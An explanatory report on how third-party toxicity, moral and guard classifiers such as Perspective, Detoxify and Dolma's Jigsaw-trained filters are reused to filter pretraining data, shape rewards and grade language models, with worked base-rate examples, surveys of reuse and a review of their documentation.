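# Reuse of small third-party toxicity, moral and safety classifiers as filters, rewards and judges in AI systems

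## What the classifiers are and how other systems use them

Toxicity, moral and safety classifiers are models that score how toxic, morally wrong or harmful a piece of text is. Many were built for one job, such as sorting the comments under news articles, and their makers then published the model, or the labelled data used to train it, for anyone to use. Developers of much larger AI systems have since used these classifiers to filter training data, provide rewards during training, and grade finished models. The classifiers range from simple word-vector models to language models of about 8 billion parameters.

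Crowd-workers' ratings of Wikipedia comments helped determine which English-language web text was used to train the language model OLMo-1B. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that works on online abuse, asked 5,000 crowd-workers to rate the toxicity of about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue about articles, and released the ratings for a public machine-learning competition. Some years later, a team led by the Allen Institute for AI trained two small classifiers on these comments to filter text for *Dolma*, a corpus of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for training language models (Soldaini, Kinney et al., 2024). The team ran the classifiers over the sentences of its web crawl, deleted every sentence that scored above 0.4, and then trained OLMo-1B on the corpus.

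The Dolma team reused Jigsaw's labels but trained its own classifiers. Other teams use a finished classifier. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Google and DeepMind filtered training text with Jigsaw's own tool. Later models may not use the same data as earlier ones. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the later OLMo 2 models use web text from a different corpus, DCLM, and only the academic, mathematical and encyclopaedic parts of Dolma.

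### How a classifier is made

Jigsaw's early work on Wikipedia shows the whole procedure. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) wanted to find the personal attacks among 63 million talk-page comments, too many for people to read. Only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 comments were attacks, which leaves a model few examples to learn from. So they added 78,126 comments written by users around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks, and 16.9% of these were attacks. At least ten crowd-workers read each comment and answered whether it contained a personal attack or harassment.

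A majority vote usually turns the ten workers' answers into one label, so a comment that seven of them called an attack is labelled an attack. Wulczyn and colleagues also tried using the fraction, here 0.7, as the label, and models trained on fractions did better, even at predicting the majority label. The labels in the Toxic Comment dataset, which the Dolma team used, are majority votes of 0 or 1, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, so anyone who has only those labels cannot tell whether the workers agreed unanimously. Raters often disagree. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments they rated.

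Wulczyn and colleagues split each comment into short runs of characters, which capture misspelled insults better than whole words do. They then adjusted the weight on each run until the model's output matched the labels as closely as possible. The model gave any comment a score between 0 and 1, which predicted what ten workers would say slightly better than the pooled opinion of three other workers did.

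That number is the classifier score, and acting on it requires a threshold, the score above which a text counts as having the property. Lowering the threshold raises both recall, the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that it flags. Wulczyn and colleagues wanted an accurate count of attacks, so they chose the threshold at which the number of false alarms equals the number of missed attacks, which was 0.425. At that threshold, the classifier caught 63% of attacks, 63% of the texts it flagged were attacks, and the false positive rate was 0.34%.

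Soldaini and colleagues chose Dolma's threshold on different grounds. They compared 0.4, which removed 5.5–7.3% of the content, with 0.0004, which removed 29.1–34.9%. A 1.2-billion-parameter test model generally did better after the heavier filtering, but they chose 0.4 because the lower threshold would have left them with too little text. They did not consider how many of the deleted sentences were actually toxic.

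Arguments about whether a classifier suits a new use often refer to its construct, the explicitly defined property it is supposed to measure. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that will probably make someone leave the conversation. This definition requires both rudeness and the likelihood of driving someone away, but Hartmann and colleagues report that the instructions to annotators required only one of them, so the labels cover more than the definition. Reuse can broaden the construct further. For its "hate" detector, the Dolma team labeled a comment as hate if Jigsaw's raters had given it any tag, unless its only tag was obscenity. An ordinary insult between two editors, with no reference to anyone's race or religion, was therefore used as an example of hate.

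Calibration is how closely a classifier's scores match how often texts with those scores have the property. Jigsaw's main tool, Perspective, came with an explanation, quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, that a score of 0.8 means 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute that the scores can be read this way, because Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic and half not. The share of toxic texts in a dataset affects what a score means. Suppose that 80% of texts scoring 0.8 in a half-toxic dataset are toxic, which is odds of 4:1. In a corpus where only 1% of texts are toxic, harmless texts outnumber toxic ones by 99 to 1. If nothing else about the texts changes, the odds for a score of 0.8 drop to 4:99, so only about 4% of texts with that score are toxic.

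Over-flagging means wrongly flagging text at a higher rate for one group, dialect or subject than for others. Even the language a text is written in can cause it. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) found that moderation by Perspective score would catch on average four times as many tweets in German as in English translations of the same tweets.

### The main families

Perspective API is a free online service that scores text for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. Google and Jigsaw launched it in 2017 for publishers with more comments than they could moderate. Google's announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, gives the example of the New York Times, whose staff reviewed an average of 11,000 comments a day and could open comments on only about a tenth of articles. The announcement suggests flagging comments for moderators,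 warning people as they type and letting readers sort a thread. In each of these uses, a person sees the comment and can overrule the score. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with about 102 million parameters, trained on 38 million human-labelled records, most of them in English. The service ends on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

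Jigsaw's public datasets are also used apart from its Perspective service. They include the Wikipedia comments and about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting plugin that, according to TensorFlow, ran on roughly 50 English-language news sites until 2017. A third competition asked entrants to build a multilingual model from the other two datasets. Detoxify, an open-source package from the company Unitary, was trained on data from all three competitions and lets anyone run something close to Perspective on their own computer. Its documentation, as quoted by Hartmann and colleagues, warns that the models score profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Thresholds can carry over from Perspective too. When a GitHub user asked what threshold to apply to Detoxify scores, mentioning the 0.7 that social scientists use with Perspective, the reply was that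 0.7 sounded like a good starting point, though the choice would depend on the use and the tolerance for each kind of error.

fastText has no connection with toxicity as such. It is a general-purpose library that represents a text by averaging learned vectors for its words and fits a simple linear classifier on top. Its attraction is cost. A team with billions of web pages to process can afford to run fastText on every sentence, which is why it turns up in corpus cleaning, with whatever toxicity labels the team has to hand.

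Moral classifiers learn from judgements about actions instead of comments. ETHICS is a benchmark of short scenarios drawn from five ethical traditions, built to test whether language models can predict ordinary moral judgements. A model trained on its "commonsense morality" portion returns a score for how wrong a described action is. Delphi, a research model from a team led by Liwei Jiang at the University of Washington, replies in words, for example that an action is wrong, okay or rude. It learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of millions of judgements by people in the United States. Human raters accepted 92.1% of its answers, against 52.3% for the general-purpose model GPT-3, according to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022). Such a figure can hide inconsistencies, such as one in the same article, where Delphi called telling a Christian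 that God does not exist "okay" but telling a Muslim the same "wrong". Delphi's makers said that nobody should use it for moral advice.

Guard models are the newest family. They are mostly fairly small language models that developers have fine-tuned to label a user's prompt or a chatbot's response as safe or unsafe under a list of harms such as violence, weapons or self-harm. Meta built Llama Guard to check both prompts and responses. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, also judges whether a response refuses the request, so that developers can measure needless refusals as well as harmful answers. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and adds a middle label, "controversial", for cases where policies differ. Some guard models, including Llama Guard, let whoever runs them write the list of harms into the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues consider this an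 improvement on a fixed notion of toxicity, but point out that it lets whoever writes the prompt decide what the model measures, and that people rarely track prompt versions.

### Filter, reward signal and judge

Developers apply a pretraining filter before they train the language model. They split the corpus into documents or sentences, score each one with the classifier, delete whatever exceeds a threshold and train on the rest. A toxic sentence that the classifier misses stays in the corpus as one among billions. When the classifier wrongly flags a harmless sentence, the mistake is unlikely to be noticed, because the sentence is deleted and no one reviews it the way a newspaper moderator reviews a flagged comment. Everyone who downloads the cleaned corpus inherits these deletions, which add to the losses from other filters. Soldaini and colleagues were surprised that their quality, toxicity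 and duplication filters overlapped very little in what they removed, so running all of them cut the corpus far more than planned.

As a reward signal, the classifier acts on a model during training. In reinforcement learning a model tries out actions or responses, receives a number for each, and changes so that the ones with high numbers become more likely. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, did this with a moral classifier and 25 text-based adventure games, in which a player types commands such as "take lamp" and the games themselves often reward theft or violence. The classifier was RoBERTa-large, a language model of a few hundred million parameters that had trained on the commonsense portion of ETHICS. In one version of the experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues turned each command into a sentence ("I take lamp."), scored it, and subtracted 0.5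 from the game's reward whenever the score passed a threshold:

shaped reward = game reward − 0.5 if the immorality score is above the threshold, and the game reward unchanged otherwise.

The researchers had also annotated the games' source code by hand, so they could repeat the training with a perfect judge in place of the classifier. On their scale of harm done to others, the ordinary agent scored 3.13 per episode, the agent with the classifier 2.15 and the agent with the perfect judge 1.26. All three made almost the same progress through the games. The classifier therefore achieved about half of the reduction in harm possible with this method, and its errors account for the rest. This is a respectable result for a model that scores 63.4% on a hard test set for commonsense morality.

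Training a model against a classifier can change how often the classifier's errors occur, because the model generates its own text and shifts towards whatever is rewarded, whereas a filter is applied to a fixed set of text. If the classifier misses a harmful action that earns points in the game, training makes that action more common, and a harmless action that is wrongly penalised becomes rarer. An error rate from a fixed test set can therefore understate how often errors will occur once a model is optimised against the classifier.

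A classifier used as a judge scores a model's output but doesn't delete or change anything. A team collects thousands of responses from a language model, scores them, and publishes the share above a threshold as the model's toxicity rate. Perspective was the judge in RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of sentence openings for testing what models write next, and in HELM, a broad benchmark suite from Stanford. Any error the classifier makes goes directly into the published result, where readers can mistake it for a fact about the model being tested. The error can then affect which model a company releases or which training method other researchers copy.

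Using one classifier in several roles makes its errors harder to find. Hartmann and colleagues describe what happens when the same tool both filters the corpus and grades the finished model. If the tool wrongly treats a dialect as toxic, the filter removes text in that dialect, the model seldom produces any, and the tool then gives the model a good grade. In their position paper, they support this claim with an argument and existing literature but do not measure the effect. Still, the argument assumes only that the tool makes the same mistakes both times, which is close to certain for an unchanged classifier.

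### Base rates: a worked example

How much harmless text a filter removes depends on the classifier and also on how rare toxic text is to begin with. Take a corpus of 1,000,000 documents, of which 1% are toxic, and a filter with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. These are invented figures, but they would look good on most test sets. There are 10,000 toxic documents, and the filter flags 9,000 of them. There are 990,000 harmless ones, and it flags 5% of those, or 49,500. It removes 58,500 documents in all, and

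9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 49,500) ≈ 15%

of them are toxic. More than five out of six deletions are mistakes. The filter has nonetheless done its job in one sense, since only about 0.1% of the remaining documents are toxic, down from 1%. A developer with text to spare might accept the trade.

The Wikipedia classifier, by contrast, has 63% recall and a 0.34% false positive rate at its threshold of 0.425. In the same corpus, it would flag 6,300 toxic documents and about 3,400 harmless ones. Roughly 65% of the deletions would be correct, but 3,700 toxic documents would remain.

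The hypothetical filter works less well as a judge than as a filter. If a model gives toxic responses 1% of the time, the filter flags 5.85% of its responses. If another model gives them 2% of the time, the filter flags 6.7%. The second model is toxic twice as often, but its published rate is only about 15% higher because false alarms make up most of both figures.

Now suppose that 100,000 of the documents are in a dialect with a false positive rate of 10% instead of 5%, and that toxicity is just as rare in them as in the rest.

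| Group | Documents | Toxic documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Share of the group removed | Toxic share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect (10% false positive rate) | 100,000 | 900 | 9,900 | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| All other text (5%) | 900,000 | 8,100 | 44,550 | 5.85% | 15.4% |

Speakers of the dialect lose nearly twice as large a share of their text as other speakers do, and eleven out of twelve of the deletions are mistakes. The dialect's share of the corpus falls just from 10% to about 9.5%, so a developer who checked only the overall mix would probably not notice a problem. The loss is also unlikely to be even within the dialect, because a classifier that reacts to particular words will remove the pages where those words are common, perhaps informal conversation, and leave the formal ones.

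Soldaini and colleagues ran a check of this kind on the Dolma filter. They collected comments from Reddit forums about particular countries, which they call a crude proxy for varieties of English, and compared the fraction that the classifier marked as toxic. The fractions for any two countries differed by less than 5%, and they took this to suggest "little to no bias". Because the check compared countries, it could not detect bias against a dialect within one country, such as African-American English. The 5% probably means percentage points, which would make it a generous margin. The two groups in the table above differ by 4.95 points, so a filter with twice the false positive rate for one dialect would have passed.

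## Surveys of papers and technical reports: where the classifiers are reused

Two research teams have tried to count this reuse. Hartmann and colleagues collected the research papers that use one tool, Perspective. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) searched for any account of filtering in the technical reports where developers describe how they built their language models. Neither team followed a classifier from its training data to the systems that end up using it, so the evidence for that comes from tracing a few cases through the original documents.

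### 241 papers that use Perspective

Hartmann and colleagues searched ACL Anthology (an archive of computational linguistics papers), Web of Science and OpenAlex, and found 768 records. After removing duplicates and obvious false hits, they screened 501 by title and abstract and obtained the full text of 397. They extracted every mention of Perspective API or Jigsaw, and every bare "perspective" near a word related to toxicity, with 400 characters on either side. The first author read the extracts, checked the full paper when they were unclear, and decided whether the paper used Perspective in its own research and for what. The team found 229 papers this way, and another 12 by tracing the datasets it was archiving back to their original papers.

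In 83 of the 241 papers, Perspective is a baseline, an existing system that researchers compare with a new detector or use to try out a new test set. In 61, researchers use it to evaluate language models, by scoring the models' output or by flagging the prompts that testers use to provoke them. Social scientists use it in 50 papers to measure toxicity in online discussion, and in 29 it is used to filter training data. The remaining 18 are critiques of the tool. Evaluating language models is about twice as common in these papers as filtering their training data, and the two together make up 40% of the papers that are not critiques.

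The figure of 29 probably overstates how often Perspective has been used to clean text for pretraining. Hartmann and colleagues also archived Perspective's scores for 77 datasets before the service closes, and sorted the datasets by the same categories. Those filed under pretraining filtering include ToxicChat, a set of conversations between users and a chatbot, and AustroTox, a collection for training detectors of offensive Austrian German. Neither is a pretraining corpus, so the category also seems to include papers whose authors used Perspective while building a much smaller dataset.

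The total number of papers is more reliable than the split between categories. The team checked the first author's decisions by giving the same extracts to a language model, GPT-5 mini. The model agreed with 97.2% of the decisions about whether to include a paper, but only 80.3% of those about its category. Where the model and the first author disagreed, the team went back to the full papers and changed three category labels. Each paper also has only one label, so a paper that used Perspective both to filter its data and to grade the finished model, a circular practice that Hartmann and colleagues criticise, is counted under only one of those uses.

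A larger limit is that the survey covers only papers that used Perspective, Jigsaw's service. Hartmann and colleagues obtained the full text of 397 papers and excluded 168 because they did not use Perspective. Most of the excluded papers had used Jigsaw's public datasets, as the Dolma filter does. A survey of everything derived from Jigsaw's labels would be considerably longer.

### Why Perspective spread

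Researchers used Perspective partly because it was free for as long as it ran. It responded in about a tenth of a second, and Jigsaw would raise a researcher's quota on request, so a study could score millions of comments at no charge. Researchers had to apply for access, and Jigsaw never made its criteria clear. Once approved, they could submit a sentence without preparing it and get back one number that seemed to need no explanation. The service eventually covered 18 languages.

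Hartmann and colleagues also point to timing and reputation. Perspective appeared in 2017, after several years of highly public online harassment and in the same year Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, developed it out of a collaboration with the Wikimedia Foundation, and the New York Times soon became a user. Jigsaw published more documentation than most commercial providers, and many academics were already working on its datasets and competitions.

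After the benchmarks RealToxicityPrompts and HELM scored models with Perspective, teams that wanted to compare their models with earlier ones had to use it too, even if they had doubts about it. Each new paper that did so gave later teams another reason to use Perspective.

This account is plausible, but Hartmann and colleagues offer it as an interpretation. They did not ask researchers why they chose Perspective, and they acknowledge that their claims about self-reinforcing adoption rest on qualitative evidence and the literature search. They also mention a simpler reason, which may have mattered a good deal. In tests on real-world posts, Perspective did better than academic hate-speech models, although it did poorly in absolute terms, so researchers who wanted the best free tool could have chosen it on merit. Papers that state their reasons give a similar mixture. *Measuring Online Hate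 on 4chan using Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2025) used Detoxify because it performed competitively and because it runs on a local computer, without the constraints of a web service.

There is less evidence from commercial software, and it is older. Jigsaw reported in 2021 that Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day, and Hartmann and colleagues name the New York Times, Vox Media and the commenting company OpenWeb among the businesses that had built it into their systems. Each request is one text sent for scoring, so a few large publishers could have sent most of them. Neither survey has comparable numbers for 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how many companies have to replace Perspective before it closes.

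### What 55 technical reports disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier chose their reports through six public leaderboards. Two of these, SuperGLUE and SQuAD, are older tests of language understanding and brought in models from the BERT generation. Two rank more recent models, MMLU-Pro by exam-style questions and Chatbot Arena by users' votes. The last two rank models on safety. They searched the resulting 47 reports for words such as "filter", "toxic", "bias" and "hate", then added papers cited in the relevant passages. They report adding 13 papers for a total of 55, but 47 and 13 make 60, so the total is best treated as approximate.

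They used these reports to derive eight strategies for keeping harmful text out of pretraining data. The table gives their classification, which usually lists related models only once, under the latest release.

| Strategy | How it works | Models and corpora listed |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative source | Train only on trusted collections such as Wikipedia | BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, DeBERTa, ERNIE 3.0, LinkBERT, Vega v2 |
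| Document seeding | Select web pages by a rule of thumb, such as links that Reddit users upvoted at least three times | GPT-3, DSIR, Mamba, MPT-7B, MAmmoTH2 |
| Quality-based | Drop pages that differ too much from a trusted collection | GPT-3, Gopher, GLaM, Mamba, MAmmoTH2 |
| Toxicity classifier | Drop text that a classifier labels as harmful | Qwen, Gemma, OLMo (Dolma), Yi-Lightning |
| Rule-based | Drop text that contains listed words or breaks simple rules | T5 (C4), Falcon, Gemma |
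| URL blacklist | Drop everything from listed websites | Falcon |
| Human in the loop | Have people choose websites or write and label examples | LaMDA, BLOOM (ROOTS), Phi-3.5 |
| Safety policy | Filter by the developer's own judgement of what is harmful | Gemini, EXAONE 3.5, RedPajama-INCITE, Llama 3 |
| None mentioned | | Alpaca, Claude, GPT-4, Zephyr, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2, Jamba, Mixtral, Nova, Reka |

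Only four of the 37 different entries are listed under toxicity classifiers, and being listed there does not mean the classifier is publicly known. Gemma's report, as quoted by Stranisci and Hardmeier, mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content", so it is unclear whether Google used Perspective, another published model or one built for the purpose. Dolma is the exception, since Soldaini and colleagues name the training data, the type of classifier and the threshold.

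Ten entries list no filtering strategy, though the developers may have filtered their data without reporting it. Two of the ten are Alpaca and Zephyr, whose makers fine-tuned existing models and so had no pretraining corpus of their own to describe. The other eight include several of the most widely used commercial models of their time.

Stranisci and Hardmeier colour each model in their table by whether its filtering method and data are fully, partly or not available. They do not total the colours in their text, so they give no count of developers who disclose nothing that another team could reproduce. They report only that most of the models come without the scripts needed to repeat the filtering. They also describe a change over time. The first models, such as BERT, came out before developers paid much attention to harmful text in training data. After an influential critique of large language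 models in 2021, several teams published their filters along with the results, and C4, for instance, is available in both filtered and unfiltered versions. Later reports tend to give a sentence or two about filtering. The newest models in the table date from the end of 2024, so the survey does not cover any later changes.

Some of the survey's statements about particular models also need checking against other documents. Stranisci and Hardmeier write, while describing their experiment running seven filters over web text, that Perspective was used in training two Google models, Gopher and Gemini. But in their own table they list Gopher under quality-based filtering and Gemini under safety policy, and the sentence they quote from Gemini's report mentions "our policies" without naming a tool. Hartmann and colleagues also state that Google and DeepMind filtered with Perspective, citing two research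 experiments on the effects of filtering. Those experiments show that researchers at both companies tried the method, but not that Gopher or Gemini was trained on data filtered this way.

Stranisci and Hardmeier write that the makers of the Pile, a large open corpus from 2020, removed toxic text with profanity-check, a small open-source classifier. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), which examined the contents of the Pile and other large corpora, contradicts this. It reports that C4 was the only one of these corpora whose makers had explicitly filtered for toxic content, and that they did it by matching keywords. Because this report comes from a direct study of the corpora, the link between profanity-check and the Pile should count as unproven.

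### From Wikipedia comments to court opinions

The best-documented chain of reuse starts with Jigsaw's labelled Wikipedia comments, which Soldaini and colleagues used to train Dolma's two fastText filters. They applied these filters to their own web crawl, to Dolma's 80 billion tokens of Reddit posts and comments, and to a copy of C4, which its makers had already filtered with a list of banned words. The C4 text used to train OLMo-1B had therefore passed a word list and two classifiers.

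Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) later used the same filters on a corpus with very different contents. *The Common Pile v0.1* describes eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, on which they trained two 7-billion-parameter language models, Comma v0.1-1T and Comma v0.1-2T. They state that they applied Dolma's two toxicity classifiers, and that these were trained on Jigsaw's Toxic Comment data, so every step from the Wikipedia comments to the Comma models is documented.

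The Common Pile paper lists 29 sources and reports using the toxicity classifiers on 12 of them, with a threshold of 0.1, compared with 0.4 in Dolma. The 12 include American court opinions, books published before 1929, online chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system and transcripts of YouTube videos. Based on the paper's training mixture, they supplied about 23% of the tokens in the main phase of training. The classifiers had learned to recognise toxicity only from Wikipedia talk pages, where crowd-workers had labelled arguments between editors, so those labels helped determine which court opinions and old books the language model was trained on. The Common Pile also includes Wikipedia's talk pages, but the classifiers were not used to filter them.

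Kandpal and colleagues report the size of each source before and after cleaning, but not the share that each filter removed, so their figures give only an upper limit for the toxicity filter. The collection of court opinions shrank from 6.92 million documents to 6.74 million, which means the toxicity filter removed at most 2.7% of them; some will have been removed for being too short. For the pre-1929 books, which also passed through a filter for scanning errors, the limit is 8.9%. Court opinions often have to quote threats and slurs, so some false positives would not be surprising, but their number can't be determined from these totals.

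The documents establish that Jigsaw's comments shaped the web text of OLMo-1B, but not that they shaped the web text of OLMo 2 or Olmo 3. OLMo 2's web pages came from DCLM. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a given text was in a model's training data, DCLM's makers chose those pages with a fastText classifier that judges quality. The Dolma filter also uses fastText but was trained on different labels. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pipeline that starts with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and essentially follows DCLM's steps. The first step removes pages whose addresses contain banned words, about 1% of the total.

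Other teams have trained new classifiers on Jigsaw's labels. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building pretraining datasets, trained a toxicity classifier on 320,000 examples from two Jigsaw datasets, with the stated aim of matching Perspective's performance. Any classifier trained this way is a separate model with its own name, but it carries over Jigsaw's idea of toxicity and any mistakes Jigsaw's raters made.

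### From Jigsaw's competitions to Detoxify and beyond

Detoxify is part of a second chain of reuse, and its documentation names the three Jigsaw competitions as the source of its training data. It has also been used outside comment sections. *DataComp* (2023) describes a very large pool of captioned images from Common Crawl, from which researchers can build training sets for models that handle both pictures and text. The DataComp team ran Detoxify over the captions and discarded an image and its caption if any category score exceeded 0.1.

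The purpose had also shifted, from flagging rude comments to flagging "not safe for work" material, which mostly means sexual content. The team picked a threshold of 0.1 by looking at what different thresholds removed. At 0.1, some explicit captions still got through, and the model had trouble with innuendo, acronyms and languages other than English, but a lower threshold sharply increased the number of harmless captions it flagged. A GitHub user was told that 0.7, seven times higher, would be a good starting point for Detoxify. Both thresholds are defensible for their purposes, which shows that a published classifier does little to determine what later users will count as harmful.

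*Measuring Online Hate on 4chan using Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* also used Detoxify to label posts. It gives the first Jigsaw competition, which used Wikipedia comments, as the source of Detoxify's training data. But one of the study's seven categories is sexually explicit language, which is a label in the later Civil Comments data and not in the Wikipedia comments. Detoxify comes in several versions trained on different competitions, so the researchers probably ran one version and described another. The mismatch does not affect their results, but a reader who wanted to know whose judgements the labels were based on would look in the wrong dataset.

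None of these documents covers the use of Detoxify in commercial moderation software. Its licence and ease of installation make such use likely, and companies have no obligation to announce it, but such use remains an assumption.

### Apertus: new filters, borrowed labels

In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) present a pair of fully open language models from Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre. They trained their own toxicity filters, one for each of nine languages (English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese), and published them.

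The Apertus team still took its labels from other groups. Most come from a dataset by the French company PleIAs, which scores text on five dimensions, including racial bias, religious bias, and violence and abuse. For Chinese, the team added comments from a second dataset that other researchers had labelled for sexual or sexist toxicity. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) reports that PleIAs decided against reusing an existing classifier after trying several from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, because they gave high toxicity scores to harmless literary and biblical passages.

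Hernández-Cano and colleagues counted a text as toxic if it scored above zero on any of the five dimensions, a low threshold chosen because toxic examples were scarce. They discarded harmless examples until the two groups were equal in size and set aside a tenth of the data for checking. They used XLM-RoBERTa, a published multilingual model, to convert each document into a list of numbers representing its content, then trained a small neural network for each language to predict toxicity from those numbers. They scored the web documents in each language and removed the highest-scoring 5%.

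Removing a fixed share of each language's documents avoids one problem with a fixed threshold. If a classifier gives German text higher scores than equivalent English text, as Nogara and colleagues found with Perspective, a single threshold deletes more German. Under the Apertus rule, German loses 5% like every other language. But the rule removes 5% regardless of how much of the text is toxic. If 1% of the documents in a language were toxic, even a filter that ranked every toxic document above every harmless one would remove four harmless documents for each toxic one. If 10% were toxic, the same filter would leave half of the toxic documents in.

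The filters also cover less of the training data than the description suggests. Apertus trained on text in 1,811 languages, but only nine have a toxicity filter. The team exempted code and mathematics, as well as two English web collections, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, because selecting for educational content had already filtered those collections. In the first of the five training stages, the English web text came from FineWeb-Edu, so the English toxicity filter was not applied to it. The exemption assumes, reasonably but without a check, that educational pages are rarely toxic.

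Another team could nonetheless repeat the filtering or measure its errors more easily with Apertus than with almost any entry in Stranisci and Hardmeier's table, because the labels, procedure, cut-off, exemptions and classifiers are all public.

### What the counts miss

The examples above also show why surveys will undercount reuse. DataComp reports its use of Detoxify in an appendix, *Data, Data Everywhere* also describes its Jigsaw-trained classifier in an appendix, and Apertus lists its exemptions in a footnote. A filter that removes one or two per cent of a corpus matters little to the people building the corpus, so they may give it a sentence or leave it out. Searches of titles and abstracts will not find such uses. Hartmann and colleagues' search terms missed 12 papers that they found only by following citations, and they could not obtain the full text of another 57.

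Stranisci and Hardmeier's reference for the Jigsaw dataset leads to an unrelated paper with "Jigsaw" in its title, about using language models to write computer programs. An automated search that used reference lists to trace the dataset's influence would therefore miss their paper.

Counting papers also gives every use the same weight. A filter applied to a corpus that dozens of teams download counts the same as a test on a few hundred tweets. Hugging Face download figures don't solve this, because they count requests for files. An automated test that fetches a classifier every hour adds nearly 9,000 downloads in a year, while a company that copies the model once and builds it into a product with millions of users adds one.

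The biggest gap is the uses that neither survey was designed to find. Stranisci and Hardmeier covered only pretraining data for English-language models. Hartmann and colleagues looked only at Perspective, and their categories do not separate out papers that used its scores as a reward signal. Neither survey covers moral classifiers that steer agents through text games, or guard models that reward or grade chatbots. The evidence on those uses consists of individual experiments, which do not show how common the uses are.

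## Reviews of documentation: what a later user can find out

Developers who reuse a classifier rarely helped build it, so they depend on what its makers wrote down. They need to know what construct it measures and what instructions the annotators followed, because these determine what a high score means. They also need to know who the annotators were and where the text came from, since a classifier trained on one group's judgements of one kind of writing may do badly on another. The maximum input length determines how much of a document the classifier processes. To choose a threshold, developers need calibration data and separate results for each language. A version number lets other people repeat the work, and a licence states whether developers may use the model.

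### Perspective

Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, used interviews, developer documentation and code repositories to work out how Jigsaw built Perspective. They quote the labelling instructions, which made Jigsaw's labels broader than its public definition of toxicity. Crowd-workers had to look for a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". A polite but tedious comment could therefore count as toxic if it seemed likely to make people leave, and a rude joke could count even if nobody minded it.

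Hartmann and colleagues doubt the link between toxicity and leaving a discussion. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. They also point out that Jigsaw defined its narrower attributes, such as insult and threat, in one sentence each and never explained how they relate to toxicity or to one another.

The rating procedure is fairly clear. According to Rieder and Skop, workers saw eight examples, took a test on comments with known answers, and then rated comments on a four-point scale without seeing the surrounding conversation. At least ten workers rated each comment, although ModsysML's *Google*, a set of notes copied from Perspective's documentation, gives three to ten. Jigsaw did not document who the workers were, yet a study listed on Jigsaw's own *Research* page found that raters' identities had a statistically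 significant effect on how they labelled comments about identity. Someone who finds that Perspective over-flags a dialect therefore cannot tell whether the raters, the instructions or the choice of comments caused it.

Jigsaw's public datasets are more informative. One contains ten separate judgements on each of 100,000 Wikipedia comments, and VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* describes a release with individual ratings from almost 9,000 people. Developers can use these to see where raters disagreed, which they can't see from the majority votes in the Toxic Comment dataset.

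Jigsaw writes in *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* that it publicly shared its training data, but it shared only some of the data. Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, explains that the models were also trained on comments that contributors did not want shared more widely. Rieder and Skop could not find out what the private data contained, and they found nothing about data or partners for languages other than English, French and Spanish.

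Some of Perspective's experimental attributes are based on moderation records from The New York Times. The newspaper gave Jigsaw 16 million moderated comments going back to 2007, with the tags its moderators had used to record why they rejected a comment. The moderators had chosen these tags for their own work, before anyone thought of training a model on them. A former community editor told Rieder and Skop that most rejected comments carried the single tag "inflammatory". Other news sites now use the resulting "likely to reject" score, so they are applying one newspaper's house rules, including whatever its moderators meant by "inflammatory".

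Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or about 85 English words. Hartmann and colleagues say the published documentation omits this limit. A developer who submitted a whole web page would have received a score for only its opening paragraph. Splitting the page into sentences would mostly have avoided the problem. The copied notes mention separate scores for each sentence of a longer comment, which could easily lead a user to assume that Perspective scored all of it. The limit may have been tighter in other scripts. Lees and colleagues trained their multilingual model on sequences of at most 512 bytes, and a Chinese character usually takes three bytes. If the live service had the same limit, it would have processed only about 170 Chinese characters.

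The copied notes also help explain why users read a score as the share of people who would find a comment toxic. They describe the training labels as proportions, so a comment that six of ten raters call toxic gets a label of 0.6. But Jigsaw normalises the model's scores, so a score may not match the proportion of raters who would call the comment toxic.

Lees and colleagues report results by language for the 268-million-parameter model that Jigsaw deployed in December 2021. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. It was 0.977 for English and 0.974 for Chinese, but 0.819 for Indonesian. The results cover 12 languages and leave out German, French, Spanish and Italian, which Perspective already handled with older models. Even with a German result, a reader might not have learned that Perspective scores German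 text too high. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if every German comment scored 0.2 higher.

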